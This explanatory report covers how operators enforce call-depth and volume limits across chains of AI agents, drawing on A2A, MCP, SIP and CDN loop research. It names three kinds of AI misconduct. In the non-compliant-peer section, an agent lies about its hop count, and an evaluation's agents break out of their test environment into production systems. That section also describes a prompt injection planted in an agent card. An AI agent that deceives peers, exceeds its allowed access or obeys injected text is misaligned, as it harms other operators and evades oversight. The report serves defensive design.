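# Enforcing interaction limits when peer agents are dishonest or do not comply

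## What are interaction limits between agents, and who is supposed to keep them?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools and other programs. Those programs are often agents too, and may belong to a different company. A *peer agent* is one that another operator runs and that exchanges requests with one's own agent. An *interaction limit* caps how long a chain of calls between agents may get, or how much work one peer may cause. Engineers at a single company can set this limit in one place, but between companies nobody controls all the machines, and the limit often depends on numbers that the peers report about themselves.

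Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that reached version 1.0 in March 2026, covers one agent handing a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers an agent using a tool or a data source. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the agent receiving the task as opaque. The caller sees a description of that agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Most problems with limits start from this opacity. A chain can also switch protocols halfway, because a developer can put another agent behind what looks to the caller like a plain tool.

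### A chain of four agents

*Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, opens with a person who asks an agent to arrange a car rental. That agent engages a second one from a different company, which calls the rental service. The running example in this report is invented and adds one more step. Maria asks her assistant, agent A, for a car in Lisbon. A hands the search to B, a travel agency's agent. B sends a request to C, a car-rental company's agent. C needs a price for insurance, so it calls D, an insurer's agent. Each agent has a different operator, and Maria has dealt only with A's.

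Maria's message to A is the *root request*, the first request of the task. Each step in which one agent passes work to the next is a *hop*, so the task takes three hops, from A to B, B to C, and C to D. The *depth* of a request is the number of hops between it and the root request. Maria's message therefore has depth 0, and the request that reaches D has depth 3. *Volume* is the number of requests, or the amount of work, that a peer causes in a stated period. Operators often measure the work in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If C sends D forty requests in an hour, C's volume at D is forty requests for that hour, whatever the reason.

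D can count those forty requests itself, but it can't see their depth, because a request from C would look the same whether C had started the task or was forwarding it. Another agent has to tell D the depth, usually through an *in-band counter*, a depth or path record that travels inside the message and that each forwarding agent has to update. (The callDepth field in software from the company Solace is one.) A writes 1, B raises it to 2, C raises it to 3, and D compares the 3 with its own limit. If the record lists the agents on the path instead of only counting them, an agent can also detect a loop by checking for its own name.

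### Loops and trees

Suppose B's operator has set it to return incomplete orders to the sender for clarification, and A's operator has set A to pass anything about cars to B. If Maria forgets to give a date, A and B keep calling each other, even though both are following their instructions. At five seconds a call, her one message leads to 720 calls an hour. If every call includes the exchange so far, the model rereads all of it each time, so the total number of tokens read grows faster than the number of calls. With 1,000 new tokens per call, the first hundred calls require reading about five million tokens. A depth limit of 10 ends the loop at the tenth call.

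Loops grow in a straight line, while trees double. Let every agent call two others: two calls at depth 1, four at depth 2, and so on to 1,024 at depth 10. With branching 2 and a depth limit of 10, one root request causes at most

2 + 4 + … + 2^10 = 2^11 − 2 = 2,046 calls.

If each agent makes b calls (b above 1) and the depth limit is L, the maximum number of calls is b(b^L − 1)/(b − 1). With a depth limit of 10, the maximum is 2,046 at two calls per agent and 88,572 at three. Lowering the limit to 5 at two calls per agent reduces it to 62. These are theoretical bounds, and most real tasks would stop long before reaching them. But just over half of the 2,046 calls go to agents at the last level, whose operators are worst placed to find out where the work came from.

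The bound holds only if every agent makes at most two calls, including retries, and passes the counter on correctly. Operators want both a depth limit and a volume limit, because a depth limit alone would let an agent call ten thousand peers at depth 1, and a volume limit alone would let a slow loop run for weeks.

### What A2A and MCP require

A2A's security chapter recommends limits on volume but does not require them. In standards texts, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks an option. Under A2A, agents SHOULD limit the rate of all operations and SHOULD return an error when a caller exceeds the limit. They MAY set different limits for different operations or classes of user. They SHOULD monitor for rapid task creation and put "appropriate limits" on message size and request complexity, but the chapter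 gives no figure for either. It has no rule on depth or loops.

A2A's main data objects also have no field reserved for depth. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from a project that builds identity services for agents, lists their fields. A task has an identifier, a context identifier, a status, artifacts (the results), a history and a metadata map. A message has its own identifiers, a role, its content, metadata, a list of extensions and references to related tasks.

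The identifiers can't reliably replace a counter, even for detecting loops. Under A2A, the agent that receives a message generates the task's identifier, so C's task and D's task have unrelated identifiers, and work that loops back to A can arrive there as a new task. The context identifier is a little better, since an agent MAY accept one from its caller. But the agent may also refuse it, so a loop check based on it is weak because any agent on the path can disable the check by refusing.

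MCP is stricter on volume. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, servers MUST rate limit tool invocations. The rule has no number, unit or time window, so a server that permits a million calls a second arguably satisfies it. The only advice on loops is in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026). Sampling lets a server ask the client's language model for text in the middle of a tool call. That text may contain further tool calls, and both parties SHOULD set iteration limits for the resulting loops. This advice covers a loop between one client and one server, which is much narrower than a chain of agents. The July revision also deprecates sampling. The feature stays in the specification for at least another twelve months, but new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt it. The advice on loops may well be removed along with the feature.

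| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, revision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Advisory: rate limits on all operations | Mandatory for servers, with no figure |
| Loops | No rule in the security chapter | Advisory, within the deprecated sampling feature |
| Depth | No dedicated field in a task or message | No reserved metadata key |

Both protocols leave limits on call volume to the receiver. To apply a limit per peer, the receiver has to know who is calling. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server MUST NOT rely on earlier requests over the same connection to establish who the client is. It also SHOULD NOT rely on the client's self-reported name and version, which the protocol does not verify, for security decisions. The receiver therefore needs credentials that it has checked itself.

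In practice, the enforcer is often a gateway, a server that sits in front of the agent and inspects the traffic. Kong's *Rate limit A2A traffic*, a vendor's guide, sets up a gateway that identifies each caller by its key and rejects anything above five requests in thirty seconds, a limit Kong set low so that readers can trigger it in a test. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy* describes a gateway that instead counts tokens in both requests and responses, and blocks a caller that has used up its allowance for the current time window. The new MCP revision makes this kind of metering easier because requests over HTTP must now state their method and name in headers, which a rate limiter can read without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

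None of these products depends on callers being honest about volume, because the gateway measures it. No equivalent exists for depth, and neither text makes anyone responsible for it.

### Where an implementer can put a counter

An operator who wants a depth limit under A2A has to add one, and the metadata map is the natural place. Its keys are strings, and its values can be anything that JSON, the common text format for structured data, can express. A's developers could add an entry such as `"hops": 1` to the request for B, but they would be relying on B's developers to read it. A's developers can instead write an *extension*, a published add-on with its own identifier that defines the entry's name and meaning. D's operator can then mark the extension as required in D's agent card, the file in which an agent describes itself to callers. Under A2A, D must return an error to a client that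 does not declare support for a required extension. MCP messages have a similar map, in which third parties can define keys under their own prefix.

A required extension forces C to declare that it supports the counter, but C can do so and still send a wrong number. According to AGNTCY, A2A's guidance on extensions is that developers should treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. AGNTCY's engineers draw a rule from this for declarations in which the caller names the operation it wants. Such a declaration may narrow what the caller could already do but must never widen it. The rule also works well for depth. A high number is a reason for D to refuse, but a low one should not get C anything it would not have got without a number.

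Several 2026 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, deal with chains of agents. All are Internet-Drafts, non-binding working documents that expire within six months. Sarker (2026) notes that MCP and A2A do not define cryptographically verifiable delegation chains, and other drafts try to supply them. Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, proposes a message header containing a chain of links. Each link narrows the previous link's permissions and does not loosen its conditions or extend its expiry, and the receiver checks every link. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, put a record of each delegation into the access token that an agent presents. Both abstracts concern what the agent at the end of the chain may do. A maximum number of hops is a different kind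 of rule, but a receiver that holds the complete chain could enforce one by counting the links.

### Four kinds of non-compliant peer

If D receives a request from C with no counter, or with a counter of 1 when it should be 3, then C is a *non-compliant peer*, one that does not follow the limit. C could have become non-compliant in four quite different ways.

C's developers may not know about the limit. They built C for plain A2A, so it has no code for the extra metadata entry and, without breaking any rule of the protocol, leaves the entry out of the new message it writes to D.

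The developers may instead have implemented the counter incorrectly. For example, a template might set the value to 1 on every outgoing call, or a time-out might trigger retries that nobody counts. C's operator would probably fix this within a day of hearing about it.

Someone else may be steering C through prompt injection, an attack that works because language models tend to follow instructions in whatever they read, including instructions an attacker has planted. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists malicious content in agent cards among the risks of A2A. For example, C might read another insurer's card and follow a hidden instruction to request four hundred quotes from D. The planted text can also change the depth C reports if the model writes that metadata, but it will have a hard time doing so if ordinary code outside the model writes it.

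The last possibility is a *dishonest peer*, one that knowingly reports a false depth or volume. For example, D refuses requests deeper than 2, but C's operator wants the quote, so C reports a depth of 1. C might do this without any human ordering it. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate objective, solving a security benchmark, broke out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems while looking for anything that would help. This was an evaluation, not a commercial deployment, but it makes it seem plausible that an agent would report a false hop count on its own. Such a case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four possibilities, because the agent's report is as false as a deliberate lie but its operator is as innocent as the victim of an injection.

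All four can result in D receiving the same message, so it matters which remedies depend on telling them apart. A limit that D applies to what it accepts does not, since a refusal stops a buggy peer and a lying one equally well. Neither does a quota that a third party counts. A clear error message or a required extension helps with ignorance and some mistakes, but not with lies. Hardware attestation, a hardware-signed statement about which program is running on a machine, can expose altered code, but an unaltered program that has read a planted instruction will still pass. Penalties and reputation depend most on the difference. A fine can change what a lying operator does and may make a careless one more careful, but it is unfair to an operator who had no way of knowing the rule.

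Some remedies also use two cryptographic tools. A *digital signature* is a short value that an operator computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. In a *signed trace*, an agent includes the hash of the previous step in its own signed step, which fixes the order of the two.

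A2A supports signatures on agent cards, which let a caller check that nobody has tampered with the description. A signature on a counter would work the same way, but it would be equally valid on a false number. If C signs a 1 when the count should be 3, D can prove that the holder of C's key signed it, but not whether the error came from a bug, an injected instruction or a lie.

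## How does a counter carried in the message fail?

D can apply its depth limit only if every agent before it has kept the record properly, and those agents belong to other companies. Computer networks had this problem long before language models. Engineers have recorded depth in messages as a number that counts down, a number that counts up, or a list of the machines already visited. A non-compliant peer can spoil the record by leaving it out (*omission*) or by putting it back to its starting value (*reset*). If the record is a list, the peer can also remove some entries and keep the rest (*selective deletion*).

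### Counting down

Every packet on the internet carries a time-to-live, or TTL, a number between 0 and 255. The sender chooses the starting value, each router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the router that brings the TTL to zero throws the packet away. Routers don't have to remember earlier packets or agree on a limit. A packet caught in a loop lasts at most 255 hops.

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up phone calls over the internet, has a similar number in the Max-Forwards header, a labelled line at the top of a message. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) requires a device that receives a request to check this number and refuse to forward the request if it is zero. Otherwise the device must subtract one and copy the result into the request it sends on. If the number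 is missing, the device must create one, which should start at 70.

Kaplan and Pascual wrote these rules because of back-to-back user agents. Such a device answers an incoming request as though it were the far end of the call, then sends a new request. Because the second request is formally new, the basic SIP standard allowed the device to give it a fresh Max-Forwards value. Kaplan and Pascual report that endless loops had occurred "numerous times" in working phone systems and had caused outages. A misconfiguration usually started the loop, which continued because the device kept resetting Max-Forwards.

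An AI agent is much more like this device than like a router. A router passes on the packet it received, whereas C runs its model on B's request and writes a different request to D. C's developers could reasonably treat the request to D as new and set its depth to 0, and A2A has no rule against this.

Omitting a countdown has the same effect as resetting it. If C drops the number and D follows the SIP rule, D writes 70 and the chain has a full budget again. D could instead refuse any request that arrives without a number. This would quickly expose peers whose developers didn't know about the limit, but a dishonest C would write the 70 itself.

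Some operators reset the number without meaning any harm. Anyone who sees that the number has fallen to 64 can infer that the request has probably made six hops, and some devices reset it to hide this for privacy or security. Kaplan and Pascual require manufacturers to turn the reset off by default but let them offer a setting that turns it on. A travel agency that wants to hide how many suppliers it uses has the same motive.

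Manufacturers had also tried to detect loops without relying on the counter. Some counted the unfinished requests between the same two parties, and others put an identifier in a field that they hoped other devices would not change. Both methods were unreliable. A legitimate request sometimes passes through the same device twice, so it is hard to set a limit on visits, and another back-to-back device on the path can interfere with the identifier.

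SIP also has a header, Max-Breadth, that limits branching by capping how many parallel copies of a request can be active at once. It too depends on the forwarders, because a device that doesn't pass the header on removes the protection for everything downstream.

### Counting up

A counter can also start at zero and rise by one at each hop. This lets each receiver apply its own limit, whereas the sender chooses the limit in a countdown. For example, D can refuse anything deeper than 2 even if B would accept 12. An honest agent can get a similar effect with a countdown by lowering a number that seems too high. Both versions still fail if an agent resets the number.

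Suppose agents A, B and C pass work around a ring, from A to B to C and back to A. (This example and the tree below are invented.) Each agent refuses any request with a count above 12. If all three count correctly, the count rises from 1 to 12 and the loop ends after four rounds. If A instead writes 1 every time, the counts repeat 1, 2, 3 and the loop never ends. The count never exceeds 3, so B and C see nothing suspicious even though they follow the rules. At five seconds a call, the ring makes 17,280 calls a day.

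Lowering the limit to 2 would break this ring, but it would also stop Maria's car order, which legitimately reaches D at depth 3. In general, one agent that resets the counter on every round can keep a ring going forever if the ring has no more members than the limit. With a limit of 12, a ring of 13 would still stop.

An agent that copies the count without adding one does much less damage. If C does this, A and B still raise the count by two in every round, and the loop ends after six rounds instead of four. Developers who can't guarantee a correct count should therefore at least make their agent copy the number it receives.

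In a tree, resets cause a different problem, because the work can end and still be far too large. With two calls per agent and a depth limit of 10, one root request leads to at most 2,046 calls. An agent at depth 10 should make no further calls. If it resets the count, it becomes the root of another full tree and adds 2,046 calls, which doubles the total. If all 1,024 agents at depth 10 reset once, they add

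1,024 × 2,046 = 2,095,104 calls.

The total is then 2,097,150, the same as an honest tree would reach with a depth limit of 20. A reset near the root adds fewer calls, because the limit already allowed the agent to make many of them. An agent at depth 1 that resets the counter once adds 1,024 calls.

Operators could do this without being dishonest. If many of them build their agents from the same template, and the template writes 1 on every outgoing call, they all reset the counter without knowing it. Because the reset happens on every call, the tree has no bound.

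### Listing the path

HTTP, the protocol of the web, has a header called Via. Every proxy, a server that forwards requests, must add its own entry to this header. Sullivan's *Preventing Malicious Request Loops* describes how Cloudflare, which runs proxies for websites, used it in 2016. Cloudflare added the word "cloudflare" to the Via header of every request it forwarded, and returned an error if an incoming request's Via header already contained it.

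A list can end a loop much sooner than a number can. In the ring of three, A finds its own name after three calls instead of waiting for twelve. The length of the list also serves as a depth count, which matters in a tree where no agent appears twice.

A peer that omits only its own name does little harm. If C passes on the list without adding itself, A still finds its own name there and stops the loop, although the depth is one too low. A reset does as much harm as before, because C sends A an empty list and A treats the request as new.

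Selective deletion takes more care than emptying the list. If C removes only A's name, A accepts the request and forwards it to B, which finds its own name and stops. C has to remove the name of every agent in the ring that checks the list for its own name. It can leave in the names of agents outside the ring, which makes the list look normal, whereas an empty list might make A's operator wonder why a rental company is asking for rental cars.

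A peer can also add false names to the list. If C adds a rival insurer, the rival will refuse the request when it arrives, because it looks as if the rival has already handled it. If the message carries a rising number instead of a list, C can report a depth that is too high. In both cases somebody loses business, but no loop is created.

### Sixteen networks and one request

The best evidence on these failures comes from content delivery networks (CDNs). A CDN is a company whose servers answer requests for its customers' websites. The servers respond from stored copies where they can, and otherwise forward the request to a destination the customer has chosen. A customer of two CDNs can set each as the other's destination, which makes requests loop between them.

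Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested sixteen providers in 2016 for *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks*. Eleven required only an email address to open an account. To find out how each provider detected loops, the researchers built a loop between the provider and their own server, where they removed or changed headers until they found one that the provider used for detection. Nine providers had a check, and no two kinds of check were compatible.

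| Provider | How it detected its own loops | What it did to other headers |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | Hop count, apparent limit 12 | No reset or removal reported |
| Tencent | Hop count, apparent limit 6 | No reset or removal reported |
| Alibaba, CloudFront, Level3 | Looked for certain text in Via | No reset or removal reported |
| Baidu, Cloudflare | Own address in one header, or the presence of another | No reset or removal reported |
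| Incapsula | Own identifier in its own header | No reset or removal reported |
| Fastly | Own server name in its own header | Let customers remove any header except Fastly's own |
| CDN77, CDNlion, CDN.net, CDNsun | No check | Reset Via |
| KeyCDN | No check | Reset X-Forwarded-For, a list of earlier addresses |
| MaxCDN | No check | Let customers remove any header |
| Azure (China) | No check | No reset or removal reported |

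The nine checks worked well inside a single provider. For example, a request that circled among Akamai's own servers would hit Akamai's limit. The seven providers without a check were all vulnerable to loops between their own servers. On MaxCDN, one of the researchers' requests had looped 59 times by the end of a sixty-second test.

Chen and colleagues judged all sixteen providers vulnerable to loops that pass through more than one provider. Any of the four that reset the Via header could defeat the checks of the three that relied on it. MaxCDN could defeat every check on the list, because its customers could write a rule to remove whichever header a check used.

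The researchers tested this with a loop through Cloudflare, CDN77, MaxCDN and a server of their own. They configured MaxCDN to delete the headers used to detect loops, along with those that grow at every hop. Growing headers eventually end many loops by accident, because servers refuse a request whose headers are too large. Many servers also cancel a forwarded request when the server that sent it to them times out and closes the connection. CDN77 did not, so time-outs could not stop the loop either.

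The researchers sent one request, which looped for more than five hours and passed through their server 17,266 times, roughly once a second. They had slowed the loop by adding a delay of 0.6 seconds per round to protect the providers. The loop seems to have ended only because Cloudflare lost its connection to their server.

Retries made loops worse. CloudFront resent a request after 30 seconds without an answer and once more after 60, and each copy started another loop. In a test, a single request had led to 3,096 requests at the researchers' server by the time they shut it down after 156 seconds. Agents that retry slow calls could multiply work in the same way, and a depth counter would not detect it because every retry has the same depth as the original.

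An attacker can also use the replies to multiply traffic. In what Chen and colleagues call dam flooding, the attacker lets requests circulate for a while and then redirects them to a server that replies with a large file. The file travels back through every hop the request has made. In a test against a stand-in server, about 3 MB of requests and replies produced about 224 MB of traffic.

Akamai disputed its place on the list. It was confident that it already had adequate counter-measures, according to CERT/CC's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. Affected* (2016), a record kept by a clearing house for security flaws. The cross-provider loop that Chen and colleagues ran did not include Akamai, and their case against it seems to rest on how the other networks treated its header. Akamai may have had another defence that they couldn't see, but its hop count would still have been lost in passing through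 MaxCDN.

The attacker in all these tests was a customer. The providers were careless or accommodating, but none had to lie for the counters to fail. CDN77 reset Via in ordinary operation and agreed to stop after the researchers wrote to it. Baidu had added its own check after a few real attacks, but hadn't foreseen that another company's features could disable that check. A dishonest peer can do everything MaxCDN's customers could do, without first finding a suitable setting.

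### What the common header fixed

Providers at first responded separately. For example, Alibaba chose monitoring and rate limits, while Cloudflare went ahead with the Via header. Sullivan asked all proxy operators to add their own entry to Via, reject requests that already contained it, and never let customers modify the header. He warned that a single non-compliant provider was enough for the attack to work against compliant ones.

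Cloudflare's *Preventing Request Loops Using CDN-Loop* (2019) reports that some web servers turn off compression when a request carries the Via header, and that about 8% of Cloudflare's enterprise customers had trouble with it. The company soon turned the Via check off and relied on two other headers instead. Those headers blocked a request the first time it came back, which inconvenienced the few customers who had good reasons to send a request through twice.

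Engineers from Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare then designed CDN-Loop, a header with no earlier uses. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019) published it in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (RFC 8586), an IETF Proposed Standard. Each CDN should add its name to the header of every request it generates or forwards, and check incoming requests for that name. The standard lets each CDN decide what to do if it finds its own name.

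The main rule is that a CDN must not let customers change or remove the header. This closes the hole that MaxCDN had left open, but only at CDNs that adopt the standard. Ludin and colleagues acknowledge that a CDN that lets customers change or remove the header can still be used to attack other CDNs, including those that implement the standard correctly.

RFC 8586 warns that any client can write a CDN-Loop header, so a CDN can't trust the contents and should make sure that nobody can use them to block legitimate requests. An operator could sign the header, but the RFC doesn't require this or define how to do it.

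A company may find its own name on the list even when there is no loop. According to Fastly's *CDN-Loop*, Fastly may add its name up to four times in a single pass through its network, depending on the customer's configuration. Cloudflare lets some requests through more than once and drops them after a set number of passes. In practice, the list often turns back into a set of counters, one for each company, each with its own limit. An agent that legitimately consults the same peer twice in a task would need a similar allowance.

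It is unclear how many CDNs comply today. Cloudflare and Fastly both document their use of the header, and http.dev's *CDN-Loop*, a secondary reference, adds "other major CDN providers" without testing any. No independent survey seems to have repeated the 2016 tests since the standard came out. New tests would matter because a provider can reliably add its own name and still let customers delete the names other providers added.

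Chen and colleagues had suggested a defence that a CDN could use alone. The CDN would generate its header's name from an encrypted keyword and a random number, so that an attacker couldn't write a rule to delete the header. This works against a network that removes named headers, but not against one that passes on only an approved set. Agents are closer to the second kind, because C writes a new message that leaves out anything its code does not deliberately copy.

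A common header will probably be harder to establish for agents than it was for CDNs. Three large companies could write RFC 8586 and deploy it across much of the web's traffic, while a chain of agents can include one run by any small firm that has published an agent card.

### The depth count in Solace Agent Mesh

Solace Agent Mesh, a product that connects a company's agents to one another, uses a counter that goes up. Its messages travel through an event broker, a server that sorts messages by topic and delivers them to the components that have subscribed. The broker carries a set of labelled values with each message. According to Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, one of these values, callDepth, records how many times agents have delegated to other agents. The delegating agent sets callDepth, and each agent has a limit on how deep delegation may go.

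The same set of values includes a signed token containing the user's identity and permissions. The component through which a task enters the mesh creates this token. The receiving agent checks the signature, takes the permissions from the token, and can also verify which agent delegated the task. The token's documented contents do not include depth, so the signature covers Maria's identity and permissions but not the number of hops.

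Solace's engineers have dealt with a closely related risk. For historical reasons, messages carry an unsigned list of permissions next to the signed token, so a compromised agent could forward a genuine token with an inflated list. Receivers therefore compare the two, accepting a list that is narrower than the token and dropping and logging anything wider. The same check wouldn't work for callDepth as documented, because there is no signed depth to compare it with.

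A misbehaving agent could therefore, in principle, delegate with a callDepth of 1 at any depth, and the next agent would have no signed value to check it against. This is an inference from the documentation, not a demonstrated exploit, and an installation may have other checks. The weakness may not matter much if one company runs all the agents and controls who can publish on the broker, because callDepth then only has to catch mistakes, and a plain number does that well. The design becomes risky when the mesh accepts agents from other operators.

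### When a counter works

Counters work when all the forwarders are honest and the threat comes from errors or outsiders. The loop over Maria's missing date is such an error, and a depth limit ends it as long as A and B both keep the count. Kaplan and Pascual also attribute most SIP loops to misconfiguration, so a counter may still prevent most loops even though it can't stop a dishonest forwarder.

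*The Generalized TTL Security Mechanism (GTSM)* (Gill, Heasley and colleagues, 2007), also known as RFC 5082, addresses attacks by outsiders. Two neighbouring routers exchange information about routes, and a distant attacker can flood one of them with forged packets that appear to come from the other. Checking a signature on every packet uses processing time, which is what the attacker wants to exhaust. The two routers therefore agree to send each other packets with a TTL of 255, the highest possible value. If a packet arrives with a TTL of 254 or less, at least one router has forwarded it, so it did not come from the neighbour and the receiver may drop it.

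The attacker can write any TTL up to 255, but every honest router on the way subtracts one, so no packet from a distance can arrive with 255. The proof depends on machines that the attacker doesn't control, and Gill and colleagues explicitly assume that each router between the attacker and the victim subtracts correctly. The check is worthless if somebody has taken over the neighbour itself. It also doesn't stop an attacker on the same local link, who is adjacent to the victim.

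Tunnels are another exception. A tunnel wraps one packet inside another, and routers along the way subtract only from the outer packet's TTL. If the tunnel ends at the victim, the inner packet can arrive with its TTL still at 255, however many routers it crossed. An agent that puts an old request into a new message has a similar effect, because the new message's count leaves out the earlier hops.

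In the car order, D would learn from the TTL check that its message came directly from C. D can already establish that more reliably from C's credentials, since Gill and colleagues say their method does not replace authentication. D wants to know how many agents came before C, and only C and the agents before it can supply that number. Even for routers, Gill and colleagues specify the check only between direct neighbours. Over several hops they expect "some small, though difficult to quantify, degree of protection", and only where the route is stable and the network in between is trustworthy.

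## What can an agent enforce on its own, without trusting its peers?

D can decide how much work to accept from C and how many calls to make because of it, even though it can't check how many agents came before C. This is *boundary enforcement*, in which an operator limits what its own agent accepts and sends, based only on what that agent observes. D can see which key C used to identify itself, when each request arrived, how long the work took and what it cost, and C can't change any of this by writing a different depth.

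### Let a claim tighten a limit, never loosen it

D can still use the depth C reports if it follows the rule that AGNTCY's engineers apply to callers' declarations, which is that a claim may narrow what a peer gets but never widen it. D's operator should first set limits that would be tolerable even if every counter were false. Suppose D accepts at most 60 requests an hour from C and refuses any request with a depth above 2. (The settings for D here and below are invented.) If C reports a depth of 3, D refuses the request. If C reports 1, the request counts toward the 60 that D was prepared to accept anyway. D should not raise the limit to 600 an hour for shallow requests, because C could then get ten times as much work out of D by always reporting 1.

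Solace Agent Mesh already treats its unsigned lists of permissions this way. Solace describes this as a temporary measure for gradual migration and plans a strict mode that will reject every mismatch. D's operator can't do the same for depth because nobody has signed it, so D has to rely on its own limits where Solace's product relies on the signed token.

The rule protects D, but it gives C no reason to be honest. C loses the sale if it truthfully reports 3 but gets the quote if it lies and reports 1. D's operator can reduce this temptation by having D respond to high numbers with something milder than a refusal. For example, D could answer deep requests from its standard price list without calling other agents.

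### What to do when the counter is missing

Many requests will arrive without a counter, since A2A doesn't define one. D's operator can choose between three policies.

| Policy | What D does | Effect on a peer that doesn't know about the limit | Effect on a dishonest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Returns an error asking for a counter | Loses service until its developers add one | Writes 1 and gets normal service |
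| Assume the maximum depth | Does the work itself but makes no further calls | Gets a reduced service | Writes 1 and gets normal service |
| Assume zero and charge the sender | Treats the sender as the source of the task and charges all resulting work to the sender's allowance | Gets normal service within its allowance | Gains nothing by writing 1 |

Some gateways already reject requests that lack the information needed to count them against a limit. LiteLLM's gateway, described in *Agent Iteration Budgets*, can require a trace ID, which links the calls in one session, and return an error if the ID is missing. MuleSoft's gateway returns an error if it can't determine whose allowance a request counts against.

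D has less reason to reject a request that lacks a depth, because it can still count the request against C's key. Rejecting such requests would also turn away every peer built for plain A2A. Assuming the maximum depth is a reasonable compromise if D's outgoing calls use most of a task's resources.

Of the three policies, only charging the sender doesn't reward a false number. (The SIP rule for a missing count also assumes a new start but charges nobody for it.) D should therefore charge C for every request, with or without a counter. It can then respond more strictly when a peer that has declared support for the counter omits the number, since that is probably a bug.

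### Capping the rate

The usual way to cap a rate is a *token bucket*. D keeps a bucket for C that holds up to b permits and gains r permits a second until full. Each request uses one permit, and D refuses any request that arrives when less than one is left. Engineers call the permits tokens, which are unrelated to a language model's tokens.

In any period of t seconds, C can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, at most b, and those added during the period, at most rt. D therefore accepts at most

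b + rt

requests from C in that time. With b = 20 and r = 0.5, C can make at most 50 requests in a minute and 1,820 in an hour.

The capacity b allows for irregular arrivals. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter from a networking textbook, gives an example in which the bucket holds four permits and gains one every three milliseconds. If a packet arrives every millisecond, the first five get through. The sixth fails because the bucket then holds only two thirds of a permit. A sender that pauses for twelve milliseconds can again send four packets at once.

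D can apply two buckets to the same peer. A small, fast-filling bucket limits sudden bursts, and a large, slow-filling one limits the total over a day. D accepts a request only if both buckets have a permit available.

*Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997) applies the same bound to network equipment, but counts bytes instead of requests. Under this standard, a device may not assume that the sender or an earlier device on the path has limited the traffic, so each device must protect its other users by itself, as D must. Devices also count any packet below a minimum size as if it had that size. Agents that measure volume in text need a similar rule, because even a one-word request takes some work to handle.

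A limit that measures text instead of requests can leave gaps. MuleSoft's gateway counts replies, so a peer can't evade the limit by sending short prompts that call for long answers. But it doesn't count the contents of files or requests for a task's status, so a peer could ask for the status thousands of times without using any of its allowance. An operator can close this gap by also capping the number of requests.

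### Capping the work in progress

A rate cap limits how quickly work arrives but not how much of it piles up. According to Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of requests in progress equals the average rate of arrival multiplied by the average time each request takes. If D accepts 2 requests a second and each takes 10 minutes, it will have

2 × 600 = 1,200

requests in progress. The reason is easiest to see if every request takes exactly ten minutes, because the requests in progress are then those that arrived in the last ten minutes. An operator who thinks of 2 requests a second as a modest limit may not have the memory or the model capacity for 1,200 tasks at once.

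Peers also influence how long a task takes. C can send D a difficult request, or start a task that needs more information and never supply it. A2A has a state for tasks waiting for input, and D's operator should set a deadline for that state as well as for active work. Deadlines vary a lot in practice. Among the CDNs that Chen and colleagues tested, Tencent's servers waited 10 seconds for an answer before giving up, and Azure's servers in China waited 900. At the same rate of unanswered requests, Azure would have ninety times as many in progress as Tencent.

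Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, limits both how fast an account can start sessions and how many it can have active at once. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a default limit of 25 new sessions a second for each customer account and a maximum session length of eight hours. The rate limit alone would allow 720,000 eight-hour sessions at once. The separate cap on active sessions is 5,000 in two American regions and 2,500 elsewhere. At 25 a second, an account with long sessions would reach the 5,000 cap after 200 seconds. It could keep starting sessions at that rate only if they lasted 200 seconds or less on average.

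These quotas apply to the whole account of the company that runs the agent, so one peer can use up the entire quota. The company has to divide the capacity between peers itself.

An agent that caps concurrent tasks still needs a rate cap. If C has 20 places at D and each task takes ten minutes, C can complete 120 tasks an hour. If each task takes a tenth of a second, the same 20 places allow 200 tasks a second.

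API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets*, a guide to another agent gateway, describes both caps for A2A traffic. The gateway counts requests by the caller's key and refuses any excess before contacting the agent, so refused requests don't use the model. The concurrency cap counts a call only until it returns, but an A2A call can return while its task is still running. If D's tasks often continue in the background, D's own code has to count them.

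### Capping money and outgoing calls

A spending cap is also useful because one request can cost a hundred times as much as another. D's operator can add up the model fees and other agents' charges that result from C's requests, and refuse further work once the total reaches a daily limit.

The timing of the check matters because D learns the exact cost of a call only afterwards. LiteLLM's gateway compares past spending with the limit before each model call and adds the new cost after it. In one LiteLLM error message, a session had spent $5.0032 against a limit of $5.00. That excess is harmless, but it could be much larger if calls run in parallel. If a session that has spent $4.99 starts twenty calls at once, each costing up to 50 cents, all twenty could pass the check and bring the total to as much as $14.99. D's code can prevent this by reserving the highest possible cost of each call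 in advance and releasing whatever the call doesn't use.

A spending cap can also fail to count spending. API7's gateway records the cost of every A2A call as zero, so A2A traffic never counts against its budgets. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that budgets have no effect if the gateway runs without a database. The global limit then lets every request through without an error. An operator should exceed each limit on purpose to see whether it works. API7 includes such a test for its rate cap, in which the reader sets the limit to one request a minute and sends two.

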